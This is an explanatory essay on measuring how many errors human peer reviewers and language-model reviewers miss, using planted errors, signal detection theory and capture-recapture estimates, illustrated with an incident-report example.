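Models are much better at recognising an error when they are told what to look for. Xi and colleagues used an automatic grader to decide whether an excerpt contained the planted error. The grader combined text matching with a language model and had access to the altered passages. It accepted 62 of the 63 searches that human graders judged successful, and only 6 of the 190 they judged failures. Matching an excerpt to a known error is easier than finding one, but the contrast with the 39.1% hit rate is large.

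A reference answer can also help a model check an incident report. If a person supplies "The error rate first went above normal at 02:02", the model only has to compare that with the draft. This method checks only the facts that the person has already established.

Tools can supply facts the reviewer doesn't have. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) had ten models judge how innovative scientific papers were. They generally did better with a structured set of tools for looking up publication data than with no tools or an ordinary web search. One exception was GPT-5.6 Sol, whose performance collapsed when it relied on the tools alone. The benchmark's scores also draw on publication data, so the tools may have given the models some of the data behind those scores. For an incident report, the equivalent tools would search the monitoring log and the job schedule.

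### Narrower questions and repeated passes

A request to "review this report" doesn't specify what to check. Xi and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Liu and Shah in which GPT-4 struggled to find errors planted in 13 papers when asked for a general review, but did better when asked specifically to find errors. The sample was very small, and the model is old. Still, asking specifically for errors takes no extra work, and research on human reviewers suggests that judging many criteria at once lowers the quality of each judgement.

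Asking narrower questions doesn't necessarily remove bias. Lukassen and colleagues asked the decision models a separate question about each of six criteria, such as accuracy and helpfulness, and averaged the answers, but the average bias barely changed. If an emotional tone lowers the score on every criterion, averaging the scores won't remove its effect.

There is some evidence that reading a document more than once helps. The system that Teo and colleagues built first outlines the paper, then reads it closely for evidence and weaknesses, and then writes a review. Its advantage over the other systems came partly from a better underlying model. When the researchers gave one of the older systems the same Claude model, its hit rate rose considerably, but the three-pass system still did much better.

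Each of those passes went deeper into the whole paper than the last. This experiment didn't test a separate pass for each kind of error, such as one for dates and another for causes. Separate passes would follow the same logic as a narrow question. A reviewer could try them on the incident report by asking first for every time in the draft that differs from the log, and then for every stated cause that came after its effect.

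### Asking a second model

A second reviewer helps only by catching what the first one missed. FLAWS offers a rough test of this, because it uses errors that a model planted and then failed to find. The table shows how many of these errors each model found within ten guesses.

| Second reviewer | Errors Gemini 2.5 Pro had missed | Errors GPT-5 had missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.0% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 39.3% | 28.3% |
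| Grok 4 | 25.9% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4% | 13.6% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns. After a miss by Gemini, every other model did better than Gemini's second attempt, but after a miss by GPT-5, GPT-5's second attempt beat all the others. Choosing a strong model seems to have mattered more here than choosing one from a different family.

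The second attempts also had some advantages. The models searched finished PDFs instead of source files, and Xi and colleagues accepted looser matches than in the first search. GPT-5 and DeepSeek typically returned nine excerpts per paper, about twice as many as the others, which gave them more chances to include the error but left any human reviewer with more to check.

Lukassen and colleagues found that different judges tend to make the same mistakes. The 2026 chat models came from four developers, yet the prompts that made them change their verdicts were largely the ones that affected the decision models, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups. Lukassen and colleagues also cite a grading study by Rao and Callison-Burch, in which about 96% of the chat models' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer on the errors where Jev was most confident.

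The judges may have agreed because some of the rewrites really did make the better answer worse, in which case they were right to change their verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues say only human judgements of the same items could settle this. Until then, a reviewer shouldn't treat two models' verdicts as independent evidence just because different companies made the models. Planted errors can show how much a second model adds.

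### Whether people and models miss the same errors

Human and automated reviews seem to focus on different things. Teo and colleagues sorted the strengths and weaknesses in reviews by topic. Human reviewers commented more on clear writing and novelty, while the automated system concentrated on whether the methods and results were valid. This suggests the two could complement each other, but a reviewer can comment on validity and still overlook a particular error.

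People and language models also show different patterns of mistakes about probability. In Imannezhad and colleagues' study, people who often overestimated the probability of "both A and B" were no more likely than others to underestimate that of "A or B". In GPT-5's answers, the two mistakes were strongly correlated (0.97). The researchers think this suggests that the model's errors, unlike people's, have a single cause.

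Experts can also find flaws that models miss. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues compared models with experts at judging long solutions to difficult problems, and the experts beat the best model on some tasks. Those results are from early 2025 and may no longer hold.

None of these comparisons shows which individual errors both people and models miss. Researchers would have to give both the same texts with the same planted errors and record which ones each reviewer catches. The results would also depend on what each reviewer could see, since an engineer and a model that both read only the draft would probably both accept 02:12, even if they reason very differently.

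## Measuring what reviewers miss with planted errors

An organisation can't tell from ordinary reviews what share of errors its reviewers catch, because nobody has a list of the errors they missed. If it plants errors in a text and records where they are, it can count how many of them the reviewers catch. Researchers have mostly done this with scientific manuscripts.

### The same errors with two results

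A 2010 experiment by Emerson and colleagues came close to testing whether the surrounding account can hide an error. They wrote two versions of a manuscript about an invented trial of antibiotics for preventing infection after joint replacements and spine surgery. In one version, one treatment worked better than the other, and in the second there was no clear difference. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, the versions were otherwise identical and contained the same five subtle errors in the same places. The researchers randomly assigned a version to each reviewer, and 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals returned reviews.

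| | Positive result | No difference |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors reported, out of five | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Reviewers who recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Average score for the methods section | 8.24 | 7.53 |

Reviewers found about 8% of the planted errors in the positive version and 17% in the other. They also scored the methods higher in the positive version, although the methods sections were identical.

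The errors stayed the same, so differences in their severity or subject can't explain the gap. But the researchers changed the paper's result, not how well each error fitted the text around it. A finding that a treatment works may make a more satisfying story than a finding that it makes no difference, but it is also more welcome news to a surgeon. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an error's surroundings affect how often reviewers report it, but weaker evidence that coherence is the reason.

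### Noticing an error and reporting it

Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, points out that counts like these include only the errors reviewers wrote down, so they set a lower bound on what reviewers noticed. A reviewer who likes a paper may not mention a small flaw, while one who wants to reject it has a reason to list everything. Emerson's reviewers might have noticed the same errors in both versions and reported more of them in the version they liked less.

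Reviewers who turned down the version with no difference may have listed extra errors to justify themselves, but some who recommended it probably reported more errors too, either because they read more critically or because they felt freer to complain. Only a fifth of those who read this version declined to recommend it. If the other four-fifths had reported 0.41 errors each, like readers of the positive version, that fifth would have had to average about 2.6 to bring the overall average up to 0.85.

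In other experiments, showing or hiding authors' names changed reviewers' recommendations but made little or no difference to how many errors they caught. Okike and colleagues sent 119 reviewers a fabricated manuscript with five planted errors. According to Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016), 87% recommended acceptance when they could see the names of prestigious authors, compared with 68% when they couldn't. As the researchers state in the University of Washington's *Testing for the Presence of Authorship Bias in Peer Review*, they had expected reviewers who saw the names to catch fewer errors, but they found no difference. Boudreau describes a similar result from 1998, when Godlee and colleagues planted eight errors in a paper for reviewers at the BMJ, a medical journal. Hiding the authors' names roughly halved the odds that a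 reviewer would recommend rejection, but reviewers in every group reported about two errors.

If a good opinion of a paper kept reviewers from reporting errors, both experiments should have found a difference, but only Emerson's did. Okike's reviewers reported fewer than one error in five on average, as he told Retraction Watch in *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016), so the count could not have fallen much. But Emerson's counts were just as low and they differed. On balance, these results are evidence against the idea that reviewers merely reported more errors in the paper they liked less, but they don't rule it out.

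A typing error in an older experiment produced a pattern like Emerson's. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent reviewers for a behaviourist journal an invented study of how rewards affect children's interest in a task. The error gave the number of children as eight, which can't be divided into threes as the study described, and the results showed 12. Of the reviewers whose version supported the behaviourist view, 25% pointed out the contradiction, compared with 71% of those whose version opposed it. The groups were tiny, and the percentages imply 3 reviewers out of 12 and 10 out of 14. Two further groups read ambiguous results and gave the harshest recommendations, but only 54% and 29% of them mentioned the contradiction, so dislike alone evidently doesn't make reviewers report an error.

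To distinguish errors that reviewers missed from errors they noticed but didn't report, researchers could ask every reviewer afterwards whether particular statements were correct. The questions would have to cover true statements too, or they would reveal the errors.

If a paper's results affect how reviewers read its methods, an editor can withhold the results. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (Button, Bal and colleagues, 2016) announced a pilot of this at the journal *BMC Psychology*, in which reviewers first judged the rationale and methods alone. Mahoney's experiment included a group of reviewers who saw no results, and 36% of them mentioned the contradiction. This group had only one sign of the contradiction, while the other reviewers had two, so the figure doesn't show whether withholding results helps.

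### How many errors reviewers usually find

The largest of these experiments was a trial at the BMJ with 607 reviewers. Each was sent three papers over several months, and each paper contained nine major and five minor errors. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the nine. In another experiment that Boudreau describes, by Baxt and colleagues, 203 reviewers for an emergency medicine journal missed 68% of ten major errors.

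Some of the BMJ reviewers attended a one-day workshop between the first and second papers, and others received a self-teaching package. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports that on the second paper, reviewers with the package found an average of 3.14 major errors, those from the workshop found 2.96, and untrained reviewers found 2.13. Training helped them find about one more error in nine. By the third paper, about six months later, the advantage had shrunk and was no longer significant after adjustment. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* puts the benefit at about half an error in nine, but that figure comes from a single study, apparently this one, so it isn't separate confirmation.

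Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejecting the second paper (92% of those given the package and 84% of those who attended the workshop, against 76% of untrained reviewers). The paper was bad enough that rejection was correct, but the trial included no sound papers, so the training may have made reviewers better at finding errors or just more willing to object.

Schroter and colleagues suspect that some reviewers stopped looking once they had found enough errors to justify rejecting a paper. If so, a low opinion of a paper can also lead a reviewer to report fewer errors.

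Even contradictions can be hard to find. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (2015), Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues asked 260 readers to search the tables and figures of a published heart study for statements that couldn't both be true. The study had 39 known discrepancies, none of them planted. On average, readers missed 95.3% of them, and 62% found none. Half of the readers were medical students, but even readers who had published research and spent at least the typical time on the task found only 11.5%.

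Many of these contradictions appear only when a reader does the arithmetic. One table gave a change of −29.3 for a measurement that had gone from 1,546 to 1,539. The actual difference is −7, but the table still looks normal. Researchers who want to compare clashing and story-consistent errors should therefore check whether each error contradicts anything and also ask readers how well it seems to fit.

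### A test that separates fit from truth

To find out whether fit hides errors, researchers need matched story-consistent and clashing errors, which FLAWS doesn't provide, and true statements of both kinds.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) study how language models decide whether to act, but the test design they use in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* would also work here. They ask whether to use a humidifier or a dehumidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one. Each tool is right in one room and wrong in the other, and the knowledge needed to answer stays the same.

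A researcher can do something similar with the sentence "Errors rose from 02:12" in an incident report. One draft of the report mentions no earlier trouble. Another adds, truthfully, that a customer complained of slow pages at 02:05, which makes 02:12 look too late. Each reviewer receives one draft and one of two monitoring logs.

| | Log shows first errors at 02:12 | Log shows first errors at 02:02 |
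|---|---|---|
| Draft without the complaint | True and fits | False and fits |
| Draft with the complaint | True but clashes | False and clashes |

In the true but clashing case, the customer just had a poor connection. The sentence is the same in all four cases, and the same part of the log shows whether it is true. Reviewers need the log, because without it nobody could tell the true and false versions apart.

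The full test would use many such sentences on different subjects, scattered among ordinary ones, and each reviewer would see only one version of each. Reviewers would mark every statement as correct or incorrect, so that their opinion of the whole report had less influence on their answers. Varying the time limit and the named author would show how much haste and trust contribute to missed errors.

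*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) recommends that tests of how well job candidates check AI-assisted work include true but surprising statements alongside the planted errors.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory gives separate measures of how well reviewers tell true statements from false ones and how readily they flag statements. It assumes that each statement arouses some degree of suspicion, and that a reviewer flags it if that suspicion exceeds a threshold. False statements arouse more suspicion on average, but some true statements arouse more than some false ones.

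Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 can't tell true from false. The threshold, written c, is how far the flagging point lies above the midpoint between the averages. A positive c means that the reviewer is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means that the reviewer flags readily. If H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate, the formulas are:

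d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, and z(84%) is about 1 because about 84% of the curve lies below that point.

Suppose reviewers flag 40% of errors that fit the story and 70% of errors that clash with it. Suppose they also flag 10% of true statements that fit and 25% of true statements that clash.

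| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements that fit | 40% | 10% | −0.25 | −1.28 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Statements that clash | 70% | 25% | 0.52 | −0.67 | 1.20 | 0.08 |

The hit rates differ by 30 points, but the sensitivities are close. If reviewers applied the lower threshold to statements that fit the story, with no change in sensitivity, they would catch 67% of the story-consistent errors. The difference in thresholds therefore accounts for about 27 of the 30 points. The false-alarm rate for those statements would rise from 10% to 28%.

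The formulas would give the same result whether reviewers deliberately lowered their threshold for statements that clash or the clash made those statements, true or false, seem somewhat more suspicious.

Small differences in sensitivity take many judgements to measure. Researchers would need about 1,100 judgements of each of the four kinds of statement to make the gap between 1.03 and 1.20 twice its standard error, a common minimum for ruling out chance. For the gap in threshold, they would need fewer than 20 of each. Both figures assume unrelated judgements, so a real test would need more. The formulas also fail if a reviewer flags none or all of the statements of one kind, because z is then infinite. A common correction adds half a flag to the count and one to the number of statements, so 0 flags out of 20 becomes 0.5 out of 21.

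### Matching the remedy to the result

The right remedy depends on which of the two measures differs between story-consistent and clashing errors.

| Result for story-consistent errors | Meaning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Similar d′, higher c | Reviewers can tell them from true statements but flag too few | Ask for flags on weaker suspicion |
| Lower d′, similar c | Reviewers can't tell them from true statements as well | Provide records, direct questions and claim-by-claim checks |
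| Lower d′, higher c | Both problems | Improve the evidence before lowering the threshold |
| No difference | Fit isn't hiding errors | Check the most harmful claims first, whether or not they fit |

According to *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), changing the payoffs in human experiments moves the threshold without changing what people can perceive. An organisation could do this by rewarding caught errors and not blaming reviewers for false alarms. If a report has 100 statements that fit its story and 10 of them are false, moving to the lower threshold in the example above would catch about 2.7 more errors and add 16 false alarms, or roughly six wasted checks for each extra error caught. That is worthwhile if a check takes a minute, but not if it takes a day.

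The same distinction applies to automated reviewers. Dong and colleagues compared two language models that had to decide when to call a tool. One was 65% accurate and the other 64%, but the first rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the second called it most of the time. The researchers then shifted the thresholds of several models, which did not significantly change their sensitivity. Accuracy rose for models that had been too reluctant to act and fell for those that had been too ready to.

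For 4 of the 16 models tested with reversed questions, apparent reluctance was mostly a preference for answering "No". Anyone testing an automated reviewer should therefore ask "Is this correct?" about some statements and "Is this wrong?" about others, so that "No" doesn't always mean the same thing.

### Estimating how many errors remain

Two reviewers who work separately can estimate how many errors are left in a document with no planted errors. Suppose Ana finds 20 real errors, Ben finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. Ben found half of Ana's 20, so his hit rate is about 50%. If his 15 are half of all the errors, there are 30. Together they found 25, which leaves about 5.

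This is the capture-recapture method, which ecologists use to estimate fish populations by marking some fish, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. The estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. The reviewers must remove false alarms before making the calculation.

The method assumes that Ana is equally likely to find an error whether or not Ben found it. Story-consistent errors can easily break this assumption. Suppose the document also contains 20 errors that fit the story so well that neither reviewer notices any of them. The counts are still 20, 15 and 10, so the estimate is still 30, but the true total is 50, and 25 errors remain instead of the estimated 5.

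The estimate is also too low when some errors are merely harder to find than others. Suppose a document has 30 easy errors that each of two reviewers catches 70% of the time, and 30 hard ones that each catches 20% of the time. Each reviewer will find about 27 errors, with about 16 in common, which gives an estimate of about 46 when there are 60. The estimate is also too low if the reviewers confer, because their lists overlap more. If one checks the dates and the other checks the causes, their lists overlap less and the estimate is too high.

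Cole and colleagues' study is strong evidence that some errors are much harder to find than others. Its 260 readers found an average of 4.7% of the discrepancies. If every discrepancy had been equally hard to find, the chance of all the readers missing a particular one would have been about four in a million. Yet they all missed a discrepancy that implied a patient had a negative score on a scale of heart-failure symptoms. Experts' lists of errors can also be incomplete. Cole and colleagues knew of 37 discrepancies before the study, and the readers found two more.

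Planted errors provide another way to estimate how many errors a document contains. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their hit rate is 60%. If they also find 18 real errors, the document probably contained about 30 real errors. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, so it makes sense to make separate estimates for errors that fit the story and errors that clash with it.

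### What a second reviewer adds

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two miss the same errors. The table shows the effect when each catches 40% of the errors.

| Relation between their misses | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches | Errors both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 36% |
| Partly shared | 20% | 48% |
| Completely shared | 0% | 60% |

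Reviewers who work separately can still miss the same errors. Suppose half of the errors are easy, with a hit rate of 70%, and half are hard, with a hit rate of 10%. The average hit rate is still 40%, but two reviewers working separately will both miss 45% of the errors. Five reviewers will all miss 30%, compared with 8% if every error had a hit rate of 40%. Almost all the remaining errors will be hard, so extra reviewers who use the same method will soon find few new errors. Giving the next reviewer different evidence, such as the job schedule, may help more.

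A second reviewer also brings more false alarms. If each reviewer has a false-alarm rate of 10% and their judgements are independent, at least one of them will flag 19% of true statements and 64% of errors. A single reviewer who was no better at telling errors from true statements could catch 56% of errors by lowering their threshold for flagging until their false-alarm rate also reached 19%. So only 8 of the 24 points that the second reviewer seems to add to the hit rate come from better discrimination.

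### Keeping the test realistic

Reviewers may notice that someone has tampered with a text. Some reviewers in the BMJ trial discovered that their test papers came from published articles. According to Schroter and colleagues, these reviewers either assumed the papers must be good or realised that someone had corrupted them and looked harder. Anyone planting an error should therefore also reword some true sentences, so that an odd phrase or a change of style doesn't give the error away.

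Reviewers can also learn what kind of error to expect. If every planted error in a series of incident reports is a wrong time, they will start checking times and miss wrong causes. Varying the type, number and position of the errors helps, as does including some reports with none. In the BMJ trial, untrained reviewers found on average 2.13 major errors in the second paper and 2.71 in the third. They may have improved with practice, or the third paper may have been easier, so researchers should give different reviewers the documents in different orders.

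Real errors are usually rarer than planted ones, and people are more likely to miss what they seldom see. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people doing an artificial screening task often missed targets that rarely appeared. Much of the effect seems to come from a higher threshold for reporting a target.

A higher threshold can even be sensible. Take a reviewer with a d′ of 1.03 who wants to make as few wrong judgements as possible, counting misses and false alarms equally. If half of the statements are false, the best threshold gives a hit rate of about 70%. If only one in ten is false, the best threshold gives a hit rate of about 5%, because most flags at a lower threshold would be mistakes. The same reviewer could therefore catch most of the errors in a test that contains many, but almost none at work if errors are rarer there. If one statement in ten were false but the reviewer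 considered a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold would again give a hit rate of about 70%.

A realistic test needs a lot of text. If one statement in 100 is false, a test with 200 errors needs 20,000 statements. Researchers could make errors frequent in most of the test and rare in a smaller part, to see how far the hit rate falls. An organisation could instead plant a few errors in its ordinary work, which might also keep reviewers alert. It would have to keep a list of them and remove every one before the documents go out.
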